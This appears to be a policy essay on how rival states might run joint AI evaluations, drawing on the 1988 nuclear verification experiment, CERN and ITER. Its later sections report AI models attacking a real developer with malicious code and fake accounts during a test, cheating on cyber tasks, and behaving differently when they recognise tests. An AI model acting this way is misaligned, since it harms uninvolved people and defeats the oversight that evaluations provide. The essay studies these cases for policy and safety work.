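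Officials claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 and called it a "direct" measurement. Lamb objected that both methods infer the yield from a signal that has passed through rock, so both depend on knowing the rock's properties. CORRTEX also depends on knowing exactly where the cable is. For a bomb of about 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

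The estimate also depends on which data analysts use. When they used 4.5 milliseconds of data from Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test, their estimates ranged from 45 to 175 kilotons and averaged 110. With a window of 3.7 milliseconds, the average was 60. They knew from experience with that kind of rock which window to use, but analysts who could choose the window after seeing the data would have had a good deal of freedom to choose the estimate too.

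CORRTEX also required foreign technicians to work a few metres from a bomb at a secret site, which Soviet officials had long resisted. In 1987 they agreed to reconsider if the Americans could show that the method measured a bomb's power without revealing its design, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The experiment therefore had to test both how accurate the measurements were and how much they revealed about the bomb's design.

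### The experiment step by step

In September 1987 the American and Soviet foreign ministers proposed full negotiations that would lead to joint experiments. In January 1988 each side visited the other's test site, because negotiators needed to know the sites before they could write detailed rules for working there. The 20 members of the American delegation to Semipalatinsk were the first Americans to set foot on a Soviet test site.

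The ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the 105-page agreement in Moscow on 30 May 1988. Soviet technicians had been working in Nevada since April.

On 28 June the two sides exchanged the yields of five past explosions each, along with seismic and geological data and rock samples from their test sites. An American official said the United States had never seen Soviet yields before. The exchange may have been as useful as the explosions that followed, because it provided the calibration that the treaty had postponed.

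Each side then installed its own equipment on the other's territory. The US Air Force flew in about 59 tonnes of CORRTEX equipment, according to *JVE at Nevada Test Site* by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The Soviets let the American team drill its hole with its own rig. In Nevada, the 45 Soviet personnel had a fenced camp that Americans could enter only by invitation. Signs near the cables connecting the Soviet instruments to the bomb warned that guards could use deadly force. In July, Soviet inspectors found tools, wire, and soil and rock samples in the luggage of three Americans leaving Semipalatinsk. The United States kept the three off the next trip, and the work continued.

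On 17 August the United States exploded a bomb about 600 metres under the Nevada desert. The test cost $25 million and had no purpose other than the experiment. The Soviet Union exploded its own bomb at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both countries measured each explosion with cables close to the bomb and with distant seismometers, and shared the data. The United States continued its ordinary weapons programme during the experiment, and exploded six other bombs while the Soviet team was in Nevada.

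### What the two sides concluded

According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured the first explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the United States over the limit. The State Department replied that the test was legal. The Soviet news agency TASS agreed, and reported that the distant seismic instruments the Americans distrusted had given 140 kilotons, as planned. All these readings were consistent with a legal test, because any imperfect method will sometimes give a figure above the limit when a country tests close to it.

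Outside scientists could not make the same comparison for the Soviet explosion, because the US government refused to release the yield. Van der Vink and Paine write that the Soviet Union had agreed to publication, but the American ambassador to the talks said in court papers that the two sides had never agreed on this. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many earlier tests. Researchers had seismic readings from a station in Norway for four of these, and all four estimates were within a factor of 1.3 of the published yields, the accuracy that officials claimed for CORRTEX. Four tests are not many, but they suggest the Soviets had been right about what seismology could do.

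The two governments accepted that the American explosion was legal but never agreed on which method the experiment had vindicated. On the day of the Nevada explosion, a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988) said the United States hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX. On the day of the Soviet explosion, before anyone could have analysed it carefully, a second statement (Reagan Library, 1988) said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive. TASS drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the Nevada explosion.

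They nevertheless agreed on new verification rules that called for measuring tests larger than 50 kilotons. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" violations and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 in September, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments*, and it entered into force that December.

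### Whether the experiment settled a real doubt

Van der Vink and Paine think the doubts about verification were largely a pretext, exaggerated by officials who wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons and so sought to delay a complete ban. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it works only when the host announces a test and prepares the site, so it cannot catch secret tests. They quote Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon job, as writing in 1988 that some people in government saw these limitations as virtues because work on CORRTEX took time away from work on a ban.

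They also point out that the administration turned down easy ways to reduce its uncertainty. In 1987 members of Congress proposed putting 12 American seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, and the Soviets seemed willing to accept them. The White House rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral. Van der Vink had directed a study of seismic verification for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which administration witnesses had attacked without providing evidence. Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned for a test ban. But their case is strong, because Longshot had revealed the bias two decades earlier, and a government that sincerely wanted to resolve it would have welcomed the stations.

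Some officials may still have had honest doubts. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains that verification always involves a political judgement about how much risk is acceptable and which violations would matter. Two senators could accept the same margin of error and still disagree about whether it was small enough. *Los Alamos Science* reports that Reagan wanted the treaty ratified before he left office, while hardliners in the Pentagon were pressing him about Soviet cheating. Some officials could therefore have backed an experiment to delay ratification, and others to make it possible.

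The participants, however, saw trust as the main benefit. On the day of the test, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said that personal contact with American physicists mattered more than any monitoring procedure, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist, recalled that the teams built confidence step by step. In February 1992, the heads of the two American weapons laboratories visited the once-secret city where Soviet scientists had built their first atomic bomb. Joint research followed, and then work to secure nuclear materials.

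This trust was real and useful, but it is hard to say how much of it the experiment caused. Relations had been improving since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and the Soviet Union collapsed three years after the experiment. Most of the evidence also comes from people who took part and were proud of it. The trust between scientists did not protect their work when relations between the governments worsened again. Mayhew (2021) describes in *Back to the Future* how cooperation between the laboratories had almost disappeared after Russia suspended a scientific agreement in 2016.

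The pretext account better explains the long delay, while the participants' account better explains what came afterwards. Van der Vink and Paine's pretext account is more worrying for anyone planning a similar experiment on AI. The treaty required very little of either side, since both had been observing its limit for years and had tested their next generation of large warheads before it took effect. If officials could sustain a weak technical objection to such a treaty for a decade, they would have much stronger reasons to dispute an AI test that might stop their country's most valuable technology. Removing a pretext is still worth something, because once Americans had used their cables to measure a bomb in Kazakhstan, nobody could claim that the Soviets would never allow it.

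### Experiments that scientists arranged themselves

Two private projects went further than the governments were willing to. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the American environmental group that Paine later worked for, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' test sites. By July, American seismologists were taking measurements less than 200 kilometres from the Soviet site, according to *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025). The teams later set off conventional explosives to test how well they could detect and measure a distant blast.

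Negotiators had usually left verification until the end, and the NRDC wanted to have the methods ready first. Arms Control Wonk credits the project with pushing the two governments into their own experiment. The project also had an effect in Congress, where the House of Representatives voted in August 1986 for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided the Soviet Union continued its own halt.

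In July 1989 the same partners tried to detect a nuclear warhead on a ship. The Soviet navy provided a cruise missile with a real warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta. The scientists measured gamma rays from the warhead's uranium and plutonium at close range, and a detector on a helicopter checked for neutrons from a distance. The US government had refused to take part. The State Department argued that shielding, or radiation from a ship's reactor, would defeat the detectors, and that they could not distinguish a cruise missile from other nuclear weapons on board. These technical objections were reasonable, but the United States was also well ahead in nuclear-armed cruise missiles, and a working detector would have made limits on them harder to refuse.

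### What it takes for rivals to believe a result

The nuclear experiments suggest five conditions that make a result easier for rivals to believe. The 1988 experiment met some of them much better than others.

| Condition | In 1988 | In a test of AI |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed question | How powerful is the explosion, and can foreigners measure it without learning the design? | How many of 100 agreed hacking tasks can the model complete? |
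| Reciprocal sites | One explosion in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan | Each party hosts a test of its own model |
| Each side's own instruments | Both teams brought cables and recorders | Both teams bring tasks and scoring software |
| Shared raw data | The governments shared it but did not publish all of it | Both teams receive everything the model writes |
| A reading fixed in advance | The sides had not settled which method would win | A danger threshold, and a rule for conflicting scores |

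Reciprocity gives each side a reason to write fair rules, since the other side can copy any trick when it hosts a few weeks later. Visitors who bring their own instruments don't have to suspect the host of tampering with them. The raw data matter because a summary figure can depend on choices the other side would want to check, as with Piledriver.

The fifth condition is the easiest to neglect. Suppose two governments agree that a model is too dangerous to release if it completes more than 30 of the 100 hacking tasks. One team counts 34 successes and the other counts 28, because they disagree about six attempts that nearly worked. Unless the governments have already decided how to settle such disputes, each will probably announce the number it prefers. They could agree to have a third team grade the disputed attempts, or to treat the model as dangerous if either team's count is above 30.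 Either rule would work, as long as they choose it before seeing the scores.

Testing before signing the main treaty also helps. The 1974 treaty made calibration depend on ratification, and both stalled. The 1988 agreement covered only the experiment, so neither government had to accept permanent monitoring to find out how it would work.

### What has no counterpart in AI

The biggest difference is that the nuclear experiment measured a physical quantity. A kiloton is the same amount of energy in Nevada and Kazakhstan, and scientists on both sides accepted the physics connecting it to a shock wave. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control has relied on such measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. Researchers are studying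 the internal workings of models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

A score on a hacking test does not directly measure how dangerous a model is. Two governments could agree that a model completed 34 tasks and still disagree about whether it could shut down a power grid. The computing power used to train a model is closer to a physical quantity, and inspectors could in principle check it by counting chips or metering electricity. But unlike a bomb's yield, computing power measures an input rather than an effect.

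Seismologists could also check their formulas against explosions whose yields they knew from other methods, mainly chemical analysis of the radioactive debris. AI researchers have no set of models with known levels of danger to calibrate their tests against. Models with planted faults are only a partial substitute, because natural faults may look different.

Unlike a bomb, an AI model may behave differently when foreigners are watching. The 1988 teams were also testing the instruments, so it made little difference which bomb the hosts exploded. In a joint AI experiment, the visitors want to measure the model itself, so if the host lent them a weaker one, they would get accurate measurements of the wrong model.

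The nuclear calibration also stayed useful for years. The rock under Kazakhstan changes so slowly that the yields of explosions in the 1970s could help scientists interpret one in 1988. But a test calibrated on this year's AI models may be inaccurate for next year's, so rivals would have to keep repeating the calibration and giving each other access.

Protecting secrets is difficult in both fields, but harder in AI. Lamb notes that chemical analysis of debris can reveal a bomb's design as well as its yield, which is one reason negotiators did not usually consider it for monitoring treaties. They had two other methods that revealed less. AI testers may not have a similar alternative, although engineers are working on ways to hide a model's details during a test. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each additional assurance about AI may expose valuable information. It adds that measures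 to protect this information leave some uncertainty, which domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. Opponents of a nuclear test ban used the factor of two in much the same way, even though both sides could measure the quantity in dispute.

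## Shared evaluations of existing AI models

A shared evaluation is the least demanding form of joint experiment, because the parties test a model that one of them has already built instead of training a new one. The work can be done in weeks. Government institutes and rival companies have tried several versions since 2024, but the United States and China have so far only agreed to talk.

### Setting up a shared test

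Suppose an American company has built a new model, and a Chinese government institute wants to find out how much the model would help a hacker. If the company chooses the tasks, it can choose ones the model fails. If the institute chooses them and sends them over early, the company can train the model to refuse them. Each side could instead write half the tasks and keep its half sealed until the test begins.

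The company will probably want to keep the model on its own computers and let the institute send tasks to it over the internet. The institute then has to trust that it is testing the right model. To run the model itself, it would need the weights (the numbers that make up the model), and giving it those would mean handing over the model. Open-weight models don't have this problem because anyone can download them.

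The two sides also have to agree on how much the testers can see. Commercial models usually come with filters that block dangerous requests, so a test of the public version measures the filters as well as the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had more access than this for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Its testers used models with the cyberattack filters switched off, and could read everything the models wrote while reasoning. Investigating a failure takes even more access. Anthropic asked METR to look into some security incidents, and agreed to hand over transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let Anthropic employees share confidential information.

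Scoring is easy if the model has to retrieve a hidden password, because it either succeeds or fails. Scoring whether the model behaved safely is much harder. Human graders are slow, so testers often use another AI model as a judge, and then they need to know how often it disagrees with the humans.

### What the government institutes have tested together

In November 2024 a group of governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes to develop common ways of testing AI. Before the network's first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on one model. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes this trial as a proof of concept. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom then led a second exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to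 the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The report on that exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), discusses nine languages in detail, including Cantonese, Kiswahili and Telugu.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and use tools to carry out tasks. The United Kingdom led the part on cyberattacks, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

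The institutes gathered 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were requests for the agent to do something plainly wrong, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests that contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Singapore ran the tasks on two models, and each institute then graded the records in one to three languages. Two other AI models graded the same records.

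The larger model passed 33 to 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one 14 to 35 percent. In the previous exercise, where models only had to hold a conversation, the best results were around 99 percent.

These numbers are hard to interpret. An agent could fail some of the innocent tasks by refusing them or by being unable to use the tools, so a low pass rate partly reflects incompetence. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 percent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, and the institutes ran each test only once. The graders also differed between languages. If an agent passes fewer tasks in Korean than in French, the cause could be the model, the translation or a stricter Korean grader, and the design can't show which. The English results are more reliable, because Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grading.

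Some graders forced borderline cases into pass or fail, while others marked them as impossible to assess. One question they disagreed on was whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without first anonymizing it.

The AI judges disagreed with the humans on between 15 and 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. They were usually more lenient. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for clarification, the humans failed it for partly complying, but some of the AI judges passed it because it had not finished. In Mandarin Chinese, however, both AI judges were stricter than the humans. If American and Chinese testers left the grading to an AI judge, they might well argue about whether the judge was reliable.

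The network used the exercise to learn about evaluation methods and did not name the models. That seems right for a practice run, and some of the lessons have been useful. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a later exercise that used more realistic tasks to study how agents leak data during routine work.

None of these exercises brought rivals together. The participants in the third were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States helped lead the first exercise but does not appear in the published lists of participants for the second and third. China was not among the founding members, which MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call unfortunate in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

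In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that it trailed the leading closed American models at cyberattacks. But from Beijing's point of view, two competitors had judged a Chinese product. Chinese scientists could check the result only if they had the same tasks and settings.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

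In the summer of 2025, the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings that August. Each relaxed some of its filters for the other's testers. In the nuclear experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union had similarly each used their own instruments at the other's test site.

Some of the findings went against the tester's interest. Anthropic concluded that o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, was overall at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. Anthropic was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which it found too willing to help with harmful requests. Fearon's problem was that parties have reasons to lie in their own favour. A company has no obvious reason to praise a competitor's product falsely, so the finding about o3 is easier to believe than the same claim would be from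 OpenAI.

OpenAI's findings show why the parties need to agree on a measure. OpenAI asked the models factual questions without letting them look anything up. Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, while another answers 90 and gets 40 wrong. The first makes fewer errors, but the second gives 50 correct answers instead of 20, so each company could reasonably call its own model better.

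The exchange was closer to two separate tests than to one joint experiment, because each company chose its own tasks and interpreted its own results. But the models were on sale to the public, so others could repeat much of the work. The two companies reportedly came close to agreeing on a second round in 2026. Taking part is voluntary, so a company that expects to look bad can decline.

### Two inquiries into the same incident

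After a routine test went wrong in July 2026, two organisations with different interests examined the same evidence. UK AISI was testing models on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had left internet access on and the filters for cyberattacks off. According to its *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its systems on 28 July.

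In 10 of 122 runs, models acted outside the permitted limits on the real internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get into the network through software maintained by a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. The developer never approved the code, and AISI found no real harm.

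The test was partly to blame. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the instructions for some challenges prohibited using the network that the intended solution required. AISI could therefore have stressed the model's conduct, and Anthropic the faulty test.

Instead, they agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the complete transcripts and a larger group could read versions without sensitive information. The two teams discussed their findings but wrote separate reports, which they published on the same day in October. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

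AISI's team wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had honestly mistaken the developer for part of the simulation. When a long task fills a model's working memory, the model continues from a summary of its progress. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack and added facts suggesting that the developer was a real person. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about its target.

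With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even with 16 such facts, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Testers who had only questioned the model would have got the right answers and missed the problem. The parties to a shared evaluation should therefore insist on watching the model work.

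The team also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how often they would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
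| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Both inquiries found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model and that newer Claude models behaved much better, but they disagreed about the reason, as XenoSpectrum explains. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) suggested that better training may have helped. AISI could not rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected that their alignment was being tested. It also lacked information about how Anthropic had trained them.

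So two expert teams with good relations and the same transcripts still could not agree on whether the danger had fallen. They might have done better to decide beforehand what evidence would distinguish improved training from recognition of the test. For example, they could have compared the old and new models only in scenarios that neither model could tell from real use.

The size of the improvement is uncertain too. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that another Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 percent with its predecessor. The rate AISI measured in its scenarios fell from 60 percent to 0.3 percent. Both results may be right, since the tests counted different things, but Anthropic's suggests that the model still needs close supervision, while AISI's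 suggests that it has nearly stopped misbehaving.

The incident also made cooperation harder. Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests, and eWeek reports that the company kept its latest model out of AISI's pre-release testing. This happened between a company and a friendly government. If a Chinese model attacked an American developer during a joint test, the experiment might end.

### What the United States and China have agreed

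Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described its purpose as a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a broader "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred name for AI.

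In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the US-China incident channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) quotes White House science adviser Michael Kratsios as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The next meeting was due by November, and the two countries planned to exchange practices for testing advanced models.

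An exchange of practices falls short of a joint test. American officials might explain how they measure whether a model helps novices make weapons, and Chinese officials might adopt the same method. Both countries would then have better tests, but neither would see the other's models, scores or raw records. If China later announced that its best model gave novices no real help, the Americans would know which test China said it had used but would have to take the result on trust.

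The incident channel does not fill this gap, because it only lets each government tell the other what it already knows and chooses to share. For a joint test, the two governments would have to pick a model, agree on the tasks, let both teams watch or repeat the runs, and decide beforehand which score would count as dangerous.

### Whether to exchange practices or test together

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, favor a modest exchange in which technical experts from both governments meet regularly and share how they test for a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems in critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its precautions depend on the other's. They take this idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and see a precedent in 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans should control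 decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Their main reason is that the two countries trust each other too little for anything more ambitious, and that bargaining would draw in disputes over chips and trade. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted away from AI risk. They would also keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Anthropic has already refused one Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, and the analyst Paul Triolo calls such access "politically radioactive" in the United States.

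Others want more than shared evaluations. Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines for acts such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and model theft. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that red lines may come, but only once the two sides have built some trust.

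The argument for joint testing is that talking may not build that trust. In 1988 the two governments visited each other's sites first, but the visits mattered because a measurement followed. Governments could exchange practices for years without either side gaining a reason to change its mind about the other's models. They might even find the exchange a convenient substitute for a test that could embarrass them.

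I think the two positions are closer than they look. MacCarthy and Schonander note that China's models are almost all open source, and recommend working together on the security of open models. American and Chinese teams could download the same model, run the same tasks on it and compare their complete records. Neither side would have to hand over a secret model, a concession Brookings considers impossible. The test would reveal little about either country's most advanced systems, but it would show, before the stakes are higher, whether the two teams can get the same result from the same model.

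### Why the results are easy to misread

Models are getting better at recognising tests, which can bias the results in either direction. If a model attacks in 60 percent of runs when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test, recognising 95 percent of tests will lower its measured rate to 3 percent without changing how it behaves in real use. Mythos 5.1 would have had to recognise 99.5 percent of AISI's scenarios as tests for recognition alone to explain the fall to 0.3 percent.

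A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may instead attack more, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In 89 percent of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its 32 percent may overstate the danger. Among the other models, the highest figure was 24 percent.

More realistic tests help. Souly and colleagues built scenarios that the tested models could not reliably tell from real use. But realism is difficult to maintain. UK AISI describes another experiment in which an AI agent inside a sealed test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of a person operating it, despite countermeasures.

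Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of completing each of 100 hacking tasks on any one attempt. A team that allows one attempt per task will see the model complete about 5 tasks, while a team that allows 20 will see it complete about 64, if the attempts are independent. If the danger threshold were 30 tasks, the first team would call the model safe and the second would call it dangerous. UK AISI found that allowing agents more computing power changes both their measured ability and how fast AI appears to be advancing. Rivals would therefore have to agree on the number of attempts, the computing power and the tools before they start.

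Models can also cheat, for example by finding the answer in a place the testers forgot to protect. AISI has found cheating in all of its tests of cyberattack ability. Testers who look only at the final score will count cheating as success, which is another reason to share complete records.

Even a good test goes out of date quickly. By the time OpenAI and Anthropic published their findings in August 2025, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1, and the exercise included neither model. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months. If two governments spend a year negotiating a test, they may be testing a model that few people still use.

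AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well at cyberattacks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. A joint test of today's best closed model would therefore give some early warning of what models that anyone can download might be able to do in half a year, though it wouldn't show whether those models would behave in the same way.

Behaviour is harder to predict than ability. In AISI's scenarios, the rate of attempted attacks by OpenAI's models rose from 0 percent with GPT-5.5 to 7 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent with GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also describes this increase. The rate for Anthropic's models rose from 8 percent with Opus 4.8 to 60 percent with Mythos 5, then fell to 0.3 percent with Mythos 5.1. Predicting each model's rate from its predecessor's would have produced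 several large errors, some too low and some too high.

Rivals who rely on shared evaluations would have to test every important new model, probably several times a year. Because they could not negotiate the tasks, access and scoring from scratch each time, they would need something close to a shared institution, with permanent staff, a common budget and standing rights of access.

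## What CERN and ITER show about shared laboratories

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France, are the two shared laboratories that proposals for AI cite most often. CERN has produced leading research for nearly seventy years. ITER has kept the United States, China and Russia working on one machine through a period of bad relations, but it expects to start research about 18 years later than its founders promised. Neither laboratory studies anything likely to give its members a military advantage soon. Atomic energy did offer such an advantage, and when the United States proposed an international authority for it in 1946, the Soviet Union refused.

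### Why European states built CERN together

After the Second World War, physicists in Europe could not keep up with those in the United States. Many of the continent's best physicists had emigrated, and few European governments could afford the large accelerators that the field needed, machines that drive particles to very high speeds so that physicists can study their collisions. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* includes among the founding documents a message that the French physicist Louis de Broglie sent to a 1949 conference in Lausanne. De Broglie wanted a joint laboratory that could take on work too large for any one nation.

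Ten states, including France and West Germany, set up a planning council for CERN in February 1952, according to CVCE's *The European Organisation for Nuclear Research*. Twelve states became founding members. The first accelerator started up in 1957, and a year later physicists used it to observe a rare particle decay that theory had predicted. This important result came about nine years after de Broglie's message.

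Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the laboratory does only pure research, has no concern with military work and must make its results generally available. Members may still withhold their own information if they think sharing it would harm their security. Rolf Heuer, a former director-general, said in a CERN statement that the commitments to pure research and openness had ensured peaceful collaboration. But governments probably also found it easier to promise openness because none of the research was likely to help a rival's army.

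CERN also offers little evidence about how enemies can share a laboratory. France and West Germany had recently been at war, but by 1953 they were on the same side. The Soviet Union never joined, although CERN physicists worked at a Soviet accelerator from the late 1960s.

### Who pays for CERN and who decides

CERN's members pay in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote. If three countries with national incomes of 500, 300 and 200 billion euros ran a laboratory on these terms, they would pay 50, 30 and 20 percent of the budget, and the other two could outvote the one that paid half. CERN's council can cap the largest share. A major new programme needs the approval of two-thirds of all members, so no single member can block it. The staff may not take instructions from any government.

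These rules let CERN plan for decades without giving in to whichever member is unhappiest. But they suit a laboratory whose decisions threaten nobody, and a superpower would find it much harder to accept being outvoted on research that affected its security.

### How two teams check each other's results

CERN's largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, smashes protons together inside several detectors, which universities and institutes from many countries build and run. Two of the detectors, ATLAS and CMS, each have their own team of thousands of scientists. The two teams search for the same new particles using different magnets and sensors, and they analyse their data separately.

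On 4 July 2012, both teams announced a new particle, which turned out to be the Higgs boson, and their measurements of its mass roughly agreed. Background noise alone would produce a signal as strong as either team's only about once in three million tries. Physicists who doubted the result from one detector could check it against the result from the other.

In December 2015 both teams saw hints of another new particle, about six times as heavy. By August 2016 they had collected much more data, and the hints had vanished. Separate teams can catch each other's faulty instruments and mistaken calculations, but chance or a fault in something they share can still mislead both. Likewise, if American and Chinese testers wrote and scored their own tasks for AI evaluations, they would catch many of each other's errors, but a model that recognised both sets of tasks as tests could mislead everyone.

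### How a superpower summit led to ITER

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as happens in the Sun. ITER will heat hydrogen to more than 150 million degrees and hold it with magnets inside a doughnut-shaped chamber called a tokamak. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), the main aim is to get about 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. ITER is meant to find out whether fusion could become a practical source of energy, and it won't generate electricity itself.

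ITER is closer than CERN to a joint experiment on AI. It addresses an open question about the future of a technology. Rivals designed the test together, agreed in advance on a target of a tenfold gain, and will share the results.

ITER dates from the 1985 summit in Geneva, where Ronald Reagan first met Mikhail Gorbachev. *The ways and means of ITER* (Åberg, 2021) describes how Soviet and American scientists lobbied to put fusion on the agenda, helped by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov's close relationship with Gorbachev. Fusion suited a joint project because the main nuclear powers had declassified their fusion research in the 1950s, and useful results were so distant that neither side risked much by sharing them. Most laboratories had also adopted the tokamak, a Soviet design, so they could agree on what to build.

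ITER still took decades to organise. Europe and Japan were each planning their own next reactors, which competed with ITER for money, and many European scientists suspected that ITER was a political gesture by the superpowers. The design work lasted until 2001. The United States dropped out in the late 1990s and came back in 2003, when China and South Korea also joined. France and Japan then competed to host the reactor until the members chose France in 2005.

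### What the members agreed to share

The European Union (through its atomic energy community, Euratom), China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the ITER treaty in Paris on 21 November 2006. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires all seven to agree on the total budget, the director-general, new members and any change in how they share the cost. They try to settle most other matters by consensus, and if they fail, they vote with weights that reflect their contributions. So any member can block the total budget or the choice of director-general, whereas CERN decides both by a two-thirds majority.

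The treaty also spreads technical knowledge. Suppose a Korean company invents a better way to weld steel while making its part of the reactor. Publicly funded fusion researchers in China and the United States can use the method for free, and companies there can buy a licence for commercial fusion on terms as good as anyone else's. If the company had a secret welding method before the project, it must let ITER's staff use that method to build and repair the machine, but the staff must keep it confidential. Other members can't demand the secret, although the company's government must try to arrange for them to buy either a licence or the finished part.

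ITER's members may use what they get from the project only for peaceful purposes. None has to transfer anything its export-control laws forbid, and all may continue their own fusion programmes. Europe pays almost half of the construction costs, and the other six members split the rest equally. US ITER's *Project History* presents this as a bargain for the United States, which gets access to all the technology and data for about 9 percent of the cost.

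### How contributions in kind bought participation

ITER's members contribute mostly in kind, making parts of the reactor at home and sending them to France. Åberg puts these contributions at 85 to 90 percent of the project's funds, an unusually high share for a scientific project of this size.

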